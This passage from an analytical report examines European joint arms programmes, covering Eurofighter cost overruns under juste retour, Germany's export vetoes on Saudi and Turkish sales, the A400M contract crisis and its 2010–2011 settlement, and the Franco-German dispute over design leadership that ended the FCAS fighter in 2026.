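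By 2011 Britain's development costs had risen from £3.2 billion to £6.7 billion. Production costs were still within the approved limit of £13.5 billion, but that sum now bought 160 aircraft instead of 232. The National Audit Office calculated that the cost of each aircraft, including development, had risen by 75 per cent. The total cost had risen by only about a fifth, so most of the increase per aircraft came from the smaller order. A state that cuts its order under *juste retour* may keep the work, but it pays more for each aircraft it buys.

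The first Typhoon reached the RAF in June 2003, 54 months late. The auditors attributed 22 months of the delay to problems with the collaborative arrangements and the other 32 to the complexity of the technology, which the rigid division of work had made worse. They traced £2.2 billion of the £3.5 billion cost increase largely to inefficient collaboration, obligations to partners and difficult technology, but could not say how much each had contributed. Another £1 billion was largely the cost of capital tied up by the delays.

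The consortium was not responsible for all of the cost overrun. The auditors' consultants found that production costs, excluding development, were similar to those of comparable aircraft, so the original estimates had been too low. Smulian (2011) reports in *PAC slams MoD's failure to control Typhoon costs* that Members of Parliament also blamed the Ministry of Defence, condemning it for being unable to control or explain the costs.

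The strongest evidence against *juste retour* is that auditors found similar problems elsewhere. In its 2001 review of joint programmes, *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation*, the National Audit Office concluded that dividing work very precisely between partners had reduced the economic benefits of buying together. It also thought such complicated arrangements might have ended some promising ventures before they produced anything.

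### The case for the Eurofighter

Britain could have tried to build a fighter alone, but it expected this to cost much more than joining the shared project. In 1988, ministers saw estimates of £2.75 billion to develop a national design and £1.8 billion for Britain's part of the joint one. If that part was a third of the total, the four countries together would spend about £5.5 billion, twice what Britain thought it would need alone. The real costs turned out much higher than these early estimates, but the estimates show how sharing can be wasteful for the group and still save each member money.

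The partners also got their aircraft. By the end of 2010 about 70 Typhoons were guarding the airspace of Britain and the Falkland Islands, and the National Audit Office's consultants thought they compared well with their rivals in air defence. Saudi Arabia had ordered 72 and Austria 15, and the project directly supported about 8,600 British jobs. The companies had built more than 600 aircraft by June 2026. Despite its criticism, the National Audit Office considered joint procurement a sensible way to reduce costs if the partners could make timely decisions.

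Governments are still buying the Eurofighter. Germany ordered 20 more in October 2025, for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to Airbus' *Germany orders 20 new Eurofighters to strengthen air superiority* (2025). Wall reports in *Eurofighter Weighs Adjusting Course In Changing Environment* that the consortium is increasing production to meet a surge in orders and had planned upgrades to keep the aircraft useful into the 2060s. Orders from partner states are weaker evidence of quality than they look, because each of these governments also has an assembly line to keep busy. Export orders are better evidence, because customers without a workshare could more easily have bought something else.

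Airbus described the German order as a bridge to the Future Combat Air System. Eight months later, France and Germany gave up on the system's fighter.

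## The right to block a partner's exports

Saudi Arabia and Turkey both tried to buy Eurofighters from Britain and waited for years because Germany would not agree to the sales. German industry does about 30 per cent of the work on each aircraft, but Germany has as much power to block exports as if it did nearly all of it.

### How a supplier of parts can stop a sale

The power to block a partner's exports comes from national licensing law. A German company needs its government's permission to send weapon parts abroad, even to a partner in the same programme. The German government (Bundesregierung) explained in *Lieferung von Eurofighter Kampfflugzeugen an Saudi-Arabien* (2006) that this requirement covers every German part of the Eurofighter, whether the finished aircraft stays in the partner country or goes to another buyer. Airbus in Germany builds most of the main fuselage, so BAE Systems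 cannot finish an aircraft for Saudi Arabia at Warton unless the German government lets that section leave the country.

Each of the four partners makes something the others need, so a sale requires the consent of all four. Spain, with 14 per cent of production, can block a sale as easily as Britain, with 37 per cent.

A partner that supplies a much smaller part can also block an export. The European firm MBDA makes the Meteor, an air-to-air missile, and its German subsidiary Bayern-Chemie supplies the propulsion system. Saudi Arabia had reportedly signed a $1.1 billion contract for Meteors to arm its Eurofighters. In February 2019, Janes relayed French reports that Germany had blocked the export. Germany could thus limit the capabilities of Saudi aircraft that Britain had delivered years earlier.

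### The Franco-German rules

France and Germany had dealt with this problem half a century earlier, when their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, agreed that neither country would normally stop the other from exporting jointly built weapons. Bruxelles2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019) dates the agreement to 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972. The agreement let French firms use German parts without much fear of losing customers.

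That confidence weakened as the two countries' policies diverged. A German security official told Defense News (2019) that Germany considers itself a "peace power", while France bases its policy on having an army that intervenes abroad. Yet companies in both countries relied on exports. When the French tank maker Nexter and its German counterpart KMW formed a joint venture, exports made up 56 per cent of Nexter's sales and about 80 per cent of KMW's, according to Defense News (2016). Talks between the governments on common export rules went so slowly that the companies completed their deal first.

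The difference became acute in October 2018, when Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, while France kept selling. The planned Franco-German fighter would need foreign buyers, and *Reworking the Franco-German Arms Export Policies* (Tran 2019) reports that Eric Trappier, the head of Dassault and chairman of the French aerospace industry association, said in April 2019 that French companies wanted the old agreement revised.

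President Macron and Chancellor Merkel announced a new, legally binding agreement in Toulouse on 16 October 2019. Two years later, France, Germany and Spain signed a version of it, whose text appears in the UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025).

For weapons that governments develop together, a state may oppose a partner's export only in exceptional situations, where the sale would compromise its direct interests or national security. It has two months to object after learning of the proposed sale. The governments must then hold high-level talks, and the objector must make every effort to propose another solution. Similar rules apply to joint projects between companies if all the governments concerned have recognised those projects beforehand.

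Other components fall under a separate rule if they make up less than 20 per cent of the finished system's value. If a French weapon worth €100 million contains €15 million of German parts, Germany must license them without delay, and France alone judges whether the sale respects both countries' international commitments. But an annex excludes many items from this rule, whatever their value, including missiles, guns, aircraft engines and the complete airframes of combat aircraft.

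A determined government can still refuse, because the agreement does not define "direct interests" or appoint anyone to decide whether a situation is exceptional. The same exception applies to parts below the threshold, and any member can leave on six months' notice. The agreement is probably more useful against delay, since a government that dislikes a joint export has to object openly within two months instead of leaving the application unanswered.

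Nobody tested the rule on the joint fighter, because France and Germany abandoned the aircraft in June 2026, long before there was anything to export (Arab News, 2026). The rule also did not govern the British sales to Saudi Arabia and Turkey, since Britain had still not joined in September 2025.

### What the Eurofighter partners promised

According to the German government, the Eurofighter partners agreed in October 1986 not to obstruct each other's sales of the aircraft. Under the agreement, a country that refuses to license its parts must let the selling partner set up an alternative source and, if necessary, must pay for it. This resembles the put option in the EADS pact, which made the French state weigh the cost of buying out Daimler before using its veto.

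News agencies nevertheless reported during the Saudi dispute that each of the four countries could veto a sale. The two accounts can be reconciled because the governments made the 1986 promise to each other, while German companies still need export licences under German law. The German government said in 2006 that it continued to examine Eurofighter parts under its own export principles. A partner could therefore complain that Germany had broken its promise, but it could not export a fuselage section from Bavaria without a licence.

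It is unclear how strong the promise is. In *Deutsche Rüstungsdeals mit Saudi-Arabien und anderen am Jemen- oder Libyenkrieg beteiligten Staaten* (2023), the German government said that seven memoranda, signed between 1986 and 1997 and amended several times since, set the terms between the partners, and that none had been published. Members of parliament had asked whether the memoranda gave any state a veto or required compensation for breaches, but the government answered neither question. A British minister had earlier told Parliament of more restrictive terms for the development phase, which allowed the partner nations to stop industry from making a sale or impose conditions on it (Hansard (1994)).

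### Saudi Arabia, 2018 to 2024

Germany raised no objection when Britain arranged the first sale of 72 Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia in 2006 without consulting it. The German government called the sale an important export success and said the political judgement was mainly Britain's to make, because the aircraft would come from there. When it licensed parts for Saudi aircraft from 2015 onwards, it cited long-standing obligations to its partners.

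On 9 March 2018 Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent for 48 more Eurofighters. By then Saudi Arabia was leading a coalition at war with the Houthi movement in Yemen, and Germany's governing parties had agreed that year not to arm countries taking part. After Khashoggi's murder that October, the German ban also stopped spare parts and weapons for the aircraft Saudi Arabia already had. Several European governments lobbied Berlin, which later confined the ban to new sales, according to Aviation Week's *German Government No Longer Opposing British Sale Of Eurofighters To Saudi Arabia*. Deliveries of some spares and weapons under existing contracts resumed only in September 2022.

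Germany caused only part of the delay. TURDEF reports that a British court's 2019 ruling against Britain's own export licences for Saudi Arabia also held up the deal.

By 2023 Germany was the main obstacle. Sven Giegold, a state secretary in the German economics ministry, spoke of "enormous pressure" from the partner countries. Within the governing coalition, Chancellor Olaf Scholz and his finance minister, Christian Lindner, were reportedly inclined to give way to Britain, while the Greens and part of Scholz's party were strongly opposed. On 12 July, at a NATO summit in Vilnius, Scholz said there would be no decision on the aircraft any time soon.

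The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, kept lobbying Scholz. Britain also considered using a legal clause to force Germany out of the programme temporarily and have the other partners make its parts. Aviation Week's *UK Prime Minister Lobbying Germany Over Eurofighter Sale To Saudi Arabia* relays British and German press reports that Britain backed away because it feared harming relations with Germany. The substitute parts would also have needed new certification, which could have delayed delivery further. If this was the clause of 1986, it protected Britain less than its wording suggests, because a promise to finance another factory does little to get aircraft to a customer soon.

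The order was potentially worth more than £5 billion. Mark Francois, a former British defence minister, told Brussels Signal (2023) that the Warton production line had nearly finished its existing work and urgently needed the sale. Britain also wanted the order to preserve skills for GCAP, its next fighter. By February 2024, RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024) had noted media suggestions that Saudi Arabia might divide its purchase between Britain and France. By blocking the sale, Germany also stood to lose roughly £1.5 billion of work for its own industry, if its share of the contract matched its share of production.

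The German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced the change of policy while in Israel on 7 January 2024. She justified it by saying that Saudi Arabia was intercepting missiles fired at Israel by the Houthis, and that it was "an open secret" that Saudi Eurofighters were involved (Janes). Shephard Media's *Sky high diplomacy* reports that experts warned against taking this explanation at face value. They had some reason for doubt, because Britain had been pushing hard for the sale, but British pressure had failed six months earlier and so cannot by itself explain the timing. Baerbock belonged to the Greens, the party most opposed to the sale, and the war between Israel and Hamas gave them a reason to change position that they could defend in public.

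### Turkey, 2023 to 2025

Turkey began seeking Eurofighters in 2023. Germany held back because of tensions between Turkey and Greece, both NATO members, and wider concerns about Turkish foreign policy. In early 2024, while Turkey was still waiting, the United States backed selling it new and upgraded F-16s, a competing fighter. RAND expected this to disappoint the Eurofighter partners.

On 23 July 2025 Britain and Turkey signed a memorandum of understanding in Istanbul, and the German government announced that it had approved the export of 40 Eurofighters. Germany's Security Council, which had previously blocked the sale, made the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). Turkey's disputes with Greece were still unresolved, so the most likely reason for the change is that Germany had a new government by then, under Friedrich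 Merz.

In both cases, German consent depended heavily on who governed in Berlin and what they could justify at home. An export customer has to judge whether German politics will still allow deliveries several years after it signs, and spare parts for decades after that.

### How far the veto restrained the use of weapons

Supporters of strict export control can point to real effects. For more than five years, Germany refused to let Britain supply more aircraft to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. It relented after Saudi Arabia began using the aircraft it already had in a way Germany approved of. Germany seems to have based its decisions on how the aircraft were used, and it accepted a commercial loss to do so.

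But the veto had much less effect on the 72 Eurofighters that Saudi Arabia already owned. To ground them, Germany would have had to withhold spare parts for as long as the war lasted, and it gave up much of that leverage when its partners objected. According to the German government's figures, it formally rejected only one application to export arms to Saudi Arabia in 2022, worth €588, though companies may have withdrawn others that they expected to fail. In the last two and a half weeks of December alone, it approved exports worth €27.5 million, all for joint projects with EU or NATO partners.

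Germany also treated customers inconsistently. Around the time of Scholz's refusal in July 2023, it approved the export of A400M transports to the United Arab Emirates, which had also taken part in the Yemen war, according to German press reports cited in the parliamentary question behind *Eurofighter-Kauf Saudi-Arabiens bei Großbritannien*. The coalition's rule concerned the buyer's conduct, though one can defend treating a transport differently from a fighter.

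Germany eventually consented to both sales, so on this evidence the veto delayed exports rather than preventing them. But these two cases may understate the veto's effect, because companies may never propose a sale they expect Berlin to reject.

### Building without German parts

The longer-term danger for Germany is that its partners stop buying from it. Anne-Marie Descôtes, then the French ambassador in Berlin, made this argument in *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen* (2019). German licences sometimes took more than a year, and some firms paid penalties or lost contracts as a result. Descôtes thought German policy was unpredictable rather than strict, because it followed domestic politics. A company planning a decades-long investment can work around a strict rule if it knows the rule. Since firms could not predict German decisions, more of them were choosing "German-free" designs,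 with no German components.

Descôtes represented a government that wanted looser rules, and the German government later rejected the charge of unpredictability. Still, prominent Germans shared the worry. In September 2022 the defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, asked which partner would invest in joint projects if it always had to fear that Germany would prevent exports. Michael Schoellhorn, who runs Airbus's defence business, said that Germany's rules hindered closer cooperation. After Germany blocked Meteor exports, Janes reported that the options included substituting components or cancelling orders.

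There is less evidence that partners have pushed Germany out of a major aircraft. Britain considered it for the Saudi order but decided against it. France complained the loudest, but it kept Germany in its fighter project and negotiated the 2019 agreement. That suggests France used the threat of German-free designs mainly to get better export rules. GCAP began without Germany in 2022, but Germany was committed to the rival project with France at the time.

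Germany may now join GCAP. Reuters' *Italy says it backs Germany joining next-generation fighter jet project* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Italian government said it fully supported German membership and dismissed a *Financial Times* report that Italy had tried to block it as misleading. Germany evidently remains an acceptable partner despite its export record, at least to Italy, which also builds the Eurofighter and had to wait for German consent to the same sales.

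Excluding a supplier is expensive once the partners have settled the design. If Germany joins GCAP during development, the existing members can require it to promise not to block exports. But the Eurofighter partners obtained such a promise in 1986, and it did not get the Saudi aircraft delivered. Giving German industry only work that a factory elsewhere could take over would be safer, but it would cost more and leave Germany with less control than the other members.

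## The A400M and cost overruns with no state in charge

The governments that ordered the A400M had seen the Eurofighter run late and over budget, so they decided to buy this military transport much as an airline buys an airliner. They would pay one company a fixed price and leave it alone until the aircraft was ready. Nearly six years after they signed, the aircraft had not flown and the first delivery was more than three years away. None of the seven buyers had the authority to rescue the programme or end it.

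### The contract of 2003

The buyers settled the main terms of the A400M programme in December 1997, according to a report by two French senators (Masseret and Gautier, 2009, *Conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M*). One company would develop and produce the aircraft under a single contract, although governments usually buy the two phases separately. Every buyer would pay the same price per aircraft. Governments would monitor the company through OCCAR, the joint procurement agency, but would not intervene, an approach known as "eyes on, hands off". A state that withdrew or cut its order without good reason would pay a heavy penalty.

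These terms had clear appeal for governments. A fixed price protected their budgets, and a single contract made clear which firm was responsible. The penalty discouraged partners from promising large orders and then buying fewer aircraft, as the Eurofighter partners had done. The hands-off rule kept other governments from meddling. EADS, which was used to selling airliners this way, seems to have wanted the commercial approach too.

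Agreeing on the orders took much longer. Italy and Portugal left. The German parliament withheld approval of a first contract signed in December 2001, then accepted 60 aircraft instead of 73. OCCAR and the company signed the final contract on 27 May 2003.

| Country | Planned, June 1997 | Contract of 2001 | Contract of 2003 | Firm orders, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 75 | 73 | 60 | 53 |
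| France | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Spain | 36 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Britain | 45 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| Turkey | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Italy | 44 | None | None | None |
| Portugal | 9 | 3 | None | None |
| Total | 291 | 196 | 180 | 170 |

The 180 aircraft cost about €20 billion at 1998 prices, or €110 million each. By 2003 the governments were in a hurry, and each pressed for something different. Britain had wanted new transports from 2004 and kept threatening to leave unless it got guarantees on the delivery date. Germany could wait longer but had little money, so it pushed the price down. Spain wanted to prove that its industry could run a large military programme, and France wanted to keep everyone on board. EADS agreed to a first delivery after six and a half years, although its own comparison showed that military transports usually took 10 to 15. Masseret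 told the other senators he personally believed the governments knew when they signed that the schedule was impossible.

The schedule also depended on a new airframe, a new engine and new navigation systems all being ready on time. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all three would be ready was about 51 per cent. According to the company, the governments refused to pay for a $500 million programme to reduce the technical risks, because they thought the contract price should cover it.

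EADS therefore carried nearly all the financial risk, but it could not simply choose the cheapest way to build the aircraft. Suppliers were supposed to compete on quality and price, yet the contract also had a "work allocation" clause that Masseret and Gautier considered very close to *juste retour*. Six teams in four countries managed the main components. Airbus Military SL, which signed the contract, was an Airbus subsidiary that relied on its parent's factories, so it could not give orders to many of the people doing the work. Alberto Fernández, who ran its predecessor, resigned in 2002 after objecting to this arrangement.

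EADS made mistakes of its own. It thought a military transport was much like an airliner, and it badly underestimated the weight and the complexity of the military systems. According to *The End for the Airbus A400M?* (Lange, 2009), Airbus also assigned its most capable engineers to its airliners because the A400M looked politically secure and less profitable.

### A European engine

The A400M needed four turboprops (turbine engines that drive propellers) of about 11,000 horsepower each, and no Western firm made one that powerful. Airbus's managers at first preferred Pratt & Whitney Canada, whose offer was cheaper than the European one, according to AIN's *How Europe’s A400M airlifter failed to take off* (2009). The governments wanted a European engine and cited sovereignty, though Lange thinks jobs were the main reason. On 6 May 2003, three weeks before the contract, Airbus chose Europrop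 International, a new consortium of France's Snecma, Britain's Rolls-Royce, Germany's MTU and Spain's ITP.

*Le suivi de l'A400M*, a follow-up report by three French senators (Auban, Reiner and Gautier, 2012), blames *juste retour* for the way these firms divided the engine work. But the shares did not closely match aircraft orders. Snecma had 32.2 per cent, Rolls-Royce 25, MTU 22.2 and ITP 20.6, although Germany had ordered more than twice as many aircraft as Britain. Rolls-Royce did some of its work in Germany. The governments seem to have cared more about each of the four largest buyers having an engine maker in the consortium than about matching shares exactly to orders.

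Airbus asked the governments to take the engine out of the contract and buy it themselves, as governments often do in military programmes. They refused because they wanted one company to answer for the whole aircraft. The governments had steered the choice of the most important supplier but left EADS liable for the result. Masseret and Gautier still hold EADS at fault for accepting the engine without getting more time or money in return, though they found no evidence showing whether it had asked for either.

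The best-known delay came from the engine control software. It contained 275,000 instructions, about three times as many as the equivalent software on the A380 or the Rafale, partly because it also had to control the propeller. MTU was responsible for the software, and Snecma built one of the two computers that ran it. The engine and its software performed well in ground tests. But the A400M also needed a civil certificate to use ordinary air routes, which required its makers to document how they had written the software.

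Europrop had not kept adequate records. In October 2008 it told Airbus Military that certification, due a year earlier, would have to wait until June 2009. AIN reports that in May 2009 Europrop admitted it had made no provision for civil certification of the software and was redoing the audit trail. Airbus Military had said publicly since 2000 that the aircraft would meet civil standards.

The consortium's structure probably contributed to this. None of its four members had authority over the others until June 2007, when Snecma and Rolls-Royce took the lead. A better-run consortium might have noticed the missing paperwork years earlier. Airbus might have noticed it too if it hadn't supervised its suppliers so poorly.

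Other components were late too. Navigation systems from two French firms, Thales and Sagem, were behind schedule, and EADS could not deliver its own two systems for navigating and flying low by reference to the terrain. The empty aircraft was also 12 tonnes heavier than planned. Masseret and Gautier concluded that the A400M would probably have been late even if its engines had been ready. The Canadian engine would also have been a new design. Political pressure made the engine more expensive and harder to manage, but it explains only part of the overrun.

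### The crisis of 2008 to 2010

The A400M's first flight was due in January 2008. EADS first admitted to problems in 2007, when it set aside €300 million for losses on the programme. By February 2009 it had set aside nearly €1.8 billion. On 9 January 2009 it asked to renegotiate the schedule and some of the technical requirements. Airbus Defence & Space's *Airbus Military and EADS propose a new approach for the A400M programme* (2009) says that EADS wanted to resume series production only once the design was mature enough.

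EADS would not commit to new dates. Lange reports that it also asked the governments to take on more of the risk and said it could not otherwise guarantee that the project was viable. EADS denied that it would consider ending the programme, but its warning still worked as a threat because production had already stopped and no other European company had a comparable aircraft to sell.

The governments could also threaten to cancel the contract and recover what they had paid, which AIN puts at €5.7 billion. They had this right if the first flight was more than 14 months late, and they gained it on 1 April 2009. But a demand for that much money could have crippled EADS, and Jean Arthuis, who chaired the French Senate's finance committee, thought it unrealistic to expect repayment.

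The three largest military powers among the buyers disagreed about what to do. France's defence minister, Hervé Morin, was willing to consider paying more to save the aircraft. His German counterpart replied *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". In Britain, John Hutton told Parliament that a delay of three or four years was unacceptable.

The buyers agreed, at France's initiative, to a standstill from 1 April to the end of July 2009, according to a French ministry reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Experts used the time to examine the programme and found it feasible. France and Germany then decided to wait another six months, according to World Politics Review's *A400M Project Highlights European Defense Paradox*. The A400M finally flew on 11 December 2009. The governments and EADS reached an agreement in principle in March 2010 and signed the amended contract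 on 7 April 2011.

### Why no state could cancel or take over

OCCAR's board for the A400M had six members, and any decision affecting the programme's cost had to be unanimous. Such a proposal could therefore pass in only one of the 64 possible voting patterns. Each member's Penrose measure, the probability that its vote is decisive when every other member is equally likely to vote yes or no, was 1/32. Germany, which had 60 aircraft on order, had no more voting power on these decisions than Belgium, which had seven.

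A government could not easily leave alone either. Before April 2009 it would have owed a penalty, and after that date lawyers disagreed about whether one state could use the cancellation clause without the others. It would also have needed another aircraft. Senators Masseret and Gautier estimated that 50 A400Ms would cost France about €8 billion, while an American fleet with the same carrying capacity would cost about €12 billion. France's old Transall transports were wearing out, and the senators expected the country's capacity for short-range military transport to fall by about half between 2008 and 2012.

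Britain was in the best position to leave the programme. It already had 24 C-130Js and six C-17s, both American transports, and could order more. RUSI's *The case against the A400M* argued for withdrawal and cited the head of EADS as saying the programme could survive without Britain. If Britain had left, the remaining buyers might have had to pay more per aircraft.

Taking charge of the programme was even harder for a state than leaving it. The contract deliberately kept governments out of the company's decisions, and OCCAR had little authority to act for them. It had to ask the member states to decide whether the engine needed a propeller brake. Masseret and Gautier contrast this with the Meteor missile, where Britain's procurement agency signed the contract on behalf of six states and hosted the programme office. They recommended giving OCCAR the power to decide or appointing one or two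 lead states. Meteor is a much smaller project, so it is limited evidence that this would have worked for the A400M. But without a lead state, EADS had no one who could quickly agree to change a requirement that had proved impossible.

### Who paid under the settlement

The overrun came to €6.2 billion, according to Auban and colleagues. EADS took €4.2 billion of it, including €2.4 billion it had already charged to its 2009 accounts. The governments paid the other €2 billion through a price increase of about €11 million per aircraft, or 10 per cent. They also waived €1.2 billion in penalties for late delivery and provided €1.5 billion in loans, which the company would repay out of export sales. Australian Aviation's *A400M contract amendment signed* (2011) confirms that the extra funding, made up of the price increase and the loans, totalled €3.5 billion.

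Germany had objected to the loans because it thought the company should honour the contract and because it opposed anything resembling state aid. Bruxelles2's *The A400M comes out of the tunnel* (2010) reports that the negotiators got around this by calling the money an "export levy facility". The company aimed to sell 280 to 300 aircraft abroad over thirty years. Defense Industry Daily's *Airbus’ A400M Aerial Transport* judged repayment unlikely on the agreed conditions, and the National Audit Office (2013) counted Britain's £175 million contribution as an increase in the programme's cost. If the company never repays the loans, the governments will have given up €4.7 billion, including the penalties, which is more than EADS's stated share.

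Governments could cover the price increase in cash or by taking fewer aircraft, as long as the total order fell by no more than ten. Germany turned seven of its aircraft into options and Britain three, each about 12 per cent of its order. Germany's remaining 53 aircraft cost about as much as 58 at the old price, slightly less than it had agreed to pay for 60. The result for Britain was almost the same. France kept all 50 of its aircraft and paid €556 million more for them, plus €417 million for the loans.

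Earlier cuts had affected the other buyers more directly. When Germany and Portugal reduced their orders before the 2003 contract, the French deputy François Cornut-Gentille complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 13748* that the cuts had raised the price of each aircraft for everyone. In 2011 the price increase was the same for every buyer, so the cost of the last cuts probably fell mainly on EADS, which had fewer sales over which to spread its development spending.

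Britain cut its A400M order from 25 aircraft to 22, but the total cost still rose. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2010* (2010) put the British programme at £3.2 billion, up from £2.6 billion when ministers approved it. The cost per aircraft had risen by about 40 per cent, from £105 million to £147 million. The report also forecast that the aircraft would enter service 73 months late.

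The settlement also improved the contract by tying production payments to how much work the company had done, rather than largely to fixed dates as before. It doubled the maximum penalty for further delay. EADS remained responsible for the entire aircraft, including the engine, although it had asked the governments to take over that risk.

### Deliveries since 2013

France received the first A400M in July 2013, four months later than the new contract promised. The early aircraft could carry cargo but do little else. The company was to add the other military functions in stages, starting with parachute drops, then full refuelling of other aircraft and automatic low-level flight, which it planned for 2018. According to Defense Industry Daily, the new delivery schedule was already obsolete in 2013.

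Exports have been the weakest part of the plan. In 2012 the French senators counted 174 aircraft on order, 170 for the founders and four for Malaysia. The total no longer included the eight that South Africa had ordered in 2005. Germany had also asked for help reselling 13 of its aircraft, which would have competed with the new ones whose sale was supposed to repay the loans.

Letovsky's *One for All and All for Themselves* describes the A400M as in service with its original buyers but with continuing problems of performance, price and delivery. The schedule agreed in 2010 ran to 2024, and Airbus is still building the aircraft in Seville in late 2026. According to Wall's *Can Airbus A400M Avoid A380’s Grisly Fate?*, the programme is entering another critical phase, which will determine whether it becomes a real success or ends like the A380.

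### Deadlock or a slow rescue

The governments reached a decision on the A400M before they lost the aircraft, so the programme was not deadlocked. They took about a year to decide after gaining the right to cancel, and another year to sign the details. The delay was expensive for air forces with ageing fleets, but some of it was useful, because after the first flight the negotiators had answers to questions they could not have settled in the spring of 2009.

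Hidden bilateral dominance does not fit well either. France and Germany led the extension of the standstill, but they disagreed about paying more, and Britain got the same kind of reduction as Germany. Because every large buyer gave up something, the case is closest to dilution, although a unanimity rule slowed the process.

Scharpf's joint-decision trap explains the rescue better than shared commitment does. Several governments cared less about the aircraft than about what they would lose if it were cancelled. The buyers had paid billions, their industries had tens of thousands of jobs at stake, and the existing contract would continue until they agreed to change or cancel it. They accepted a compromise that none of them would have chosen in 2003.

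The theory of hold-up fits less well. EADS did get better terms after its customers had paid and were running out of alternatives, but it also absorbed two thirds of a real loss. Among the governments, France had the most urgent need for the aircraft and paid the full increase in cash, as the theory predicts. Britain had the best outside option, yet its reduction was no larger than Germany's.

A lead state would probably have shortened the crisis, but it might not have prevented it. Britain was buying the Nimrod MRA4 reconnaissance aircraft alone, and according to the National Audit Office's 2010 report, it had cut its order from 21 to nine and each aircraft cost three times as much as expected. Lange points out that the American C-17 and C-130J also had serious development problems. Auban and colleagues describe the A400M's ten years from contract to delivery as record speed for a military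 programme of its size, which suggests that much of the delay came from setting a delivery date nobody could have met. They belonged to the parliament of the country that had worked hardest to save the aircraft, but the comparison with other transports supports their view.

The buyers found it harder to agree outside a crisis. Auban and colleagues estimated that each euro spent buying equipment leads to about two spent maintaining it, so a joint maintenance contract could have saved a great deal. Germany had chosen to handle maintenance separately in 2007. In July 2012, with the first delivery less than a year away, France was still trying to sign a temporary contract for itself and hoped that Britain, and perhaps Germany, would join a longer one later.

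## Who leads the design of a shared fighter

The four companies that built the A400M's engine went four years without a leader. France and Germany gave Dassault the lead on the fighter in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) early on, but they never agreed on which decisions Dassault could make as leader, and in June 2026 they abandoned the aircraft.

### What the lead designer decides

A firm with design authority makes the final decision on technical questions. A fighter raises many of these because its parts constrain each other closely. A stealthy aircraft, for example, carries its missiles inside the fuselage. If an air force asks for a longer missile, the weapons bay has to grow. That may displace a fuel tank or an air duct and change the aircraft's outer shape, which may make it easier to detect by radar. Different firms may be designing these parts, so someone has to decide which firm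 must change its design.

A partner can have a large workshare or a vote without leading the design. Government boards vote on budgets, requirements and aircraft numbers, and a state with a veto on those matters may have no say over design choices such as the shape of the tail.

Design authority and workshare are hard to separate in practice. A lead designer that can choose its own suppliers can give the work to its own factories or to firms it already knows. But if the partners have fixed everyone's share in advance, the lead designer cannot replace a supplier that performs badly, and is responsible for an aircraft it does not fully control. Access to technical data causes a similar conflict. A partner needs the data to modify its aircraft later without the lead firm's help, but the lead firm relies on it to stay ahead of its competitors.

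Partners can organise a joint design in two ways. The first is to let the most capable firm lead, choose its suppliers and take the blame if the aircraft fails. Dassault's preferred example of this approach was nEUROn, an experimental stealth drone that first flew in 2012. Dassault led the project, and firms from five other countries worked under it. It is a limited precedent because nEUROn was a single demonstrator and no country had a production line to protect.

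Alternatively, the partners can decide jointly and each keep part of the design work. The Eurofighter came closer to this, and its auditors complained that the joint company could not impose its authority when problems arose. But joint design lets every partner keep engineers who can design an aircraft, which makes the project easier for governments to fund.

### FCAS from 2017 to 2025

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017 alongside a joint tank, the Main Ground Combat System. RUSI's *FCAS* describes the programme as primarily political, conceived when defence budgets were limited and Franco-German relations seemed to need a reset. France would lead on the aircraft and Germany on the tank, so each government could defend a concession on one project by pointing to its lead on the other. At the Berlin air show in 2018, Airbus and Dassault agreed to work together, according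 to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*.

In FCAS, Dassault led on the fighter, while Airbus led on the drones and the combat cloud. Spain joined as an equal partner in 2019, before the first phase of work began in 2020. Each country was to have a third of the work on the fighter.

Spain's entry gave Airbus two of the three shares, because it represented both Germany and Spain. Dassault complained that it was supposed to lead the design with half as much of the work as Airbus. The complaint was reasonable when comparing the companies but less so when comparing the countries, since Germany and Spain were separate customers with their own factories and neither had a larger share than France.

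By 2022 the companies could not agree on how to continue. According to RUSI, only intervention at the highest political level settled the division of work and each side's access to the other's existing intellectual property. The project then moved into Phase 1B, which covered concepts and technology. That compromise lasted about three years, probably because firms can study concepts without giving up much. Building a test aircraft would require a single design, and someone would have to choose it.

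The next phase was due to start in 2025, but Airbus and Dassault did not submit the bids it required. That summer German media reported that Dassault wanted about 80 per cent of the work on the fighter. Under that split, if the three states still paid equally, Germany and Spain would together have covered two thirds of the cost and received about a fifth of the work.

### How the fighter ended

Officials and ministers met through the summer and autumn of 2025 without finding a solution, and the dispute went back to the heads of government. According to RUSI, France and Germany promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not issue one, and they failed to reach agreement at the Munich Security Conference in February and again in mid-April. Space War reports that two mediators, one from each country, were asked in March to draft proposals to save the project but could not produce a solution.

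Merz and Macron discussed the fighter again in early June, on the sidelines of a summit in Montenegro. Rinke reports that they saw no prospect of ending the deadlock. On 8 June officials in Berlin and Paris announced that the two countries would not build the aircraft together. The combat cloud and the other systems around the fighter would continue under the name FCAS. A European source told Rinke that this let Macron save face, since he could give up the fighter without declaring the whole project dead.

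RUSI had thought beforehand that two separate fighters would probably need different engines, and that detailed joint work on drones, electronics and software would be hard to maintain. The two countries can still agree on common technical standards so that their aircraft can exchange data, but that is a much smaller project than the one they launched.

FCAS meets the definition of deadlock more clearly than any of the earlier cases. Both companies had proposals and could block each other's, and the governments missed one deadline after another until the project lapsed. The decision to end it was also bilateral. Officials described it as one that Merz and Macron had reached, although Spain was a full member. Spain could not have rescued the aircraft, because the project needed both France and Germany.

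### The arguments of Dassault and Airbus

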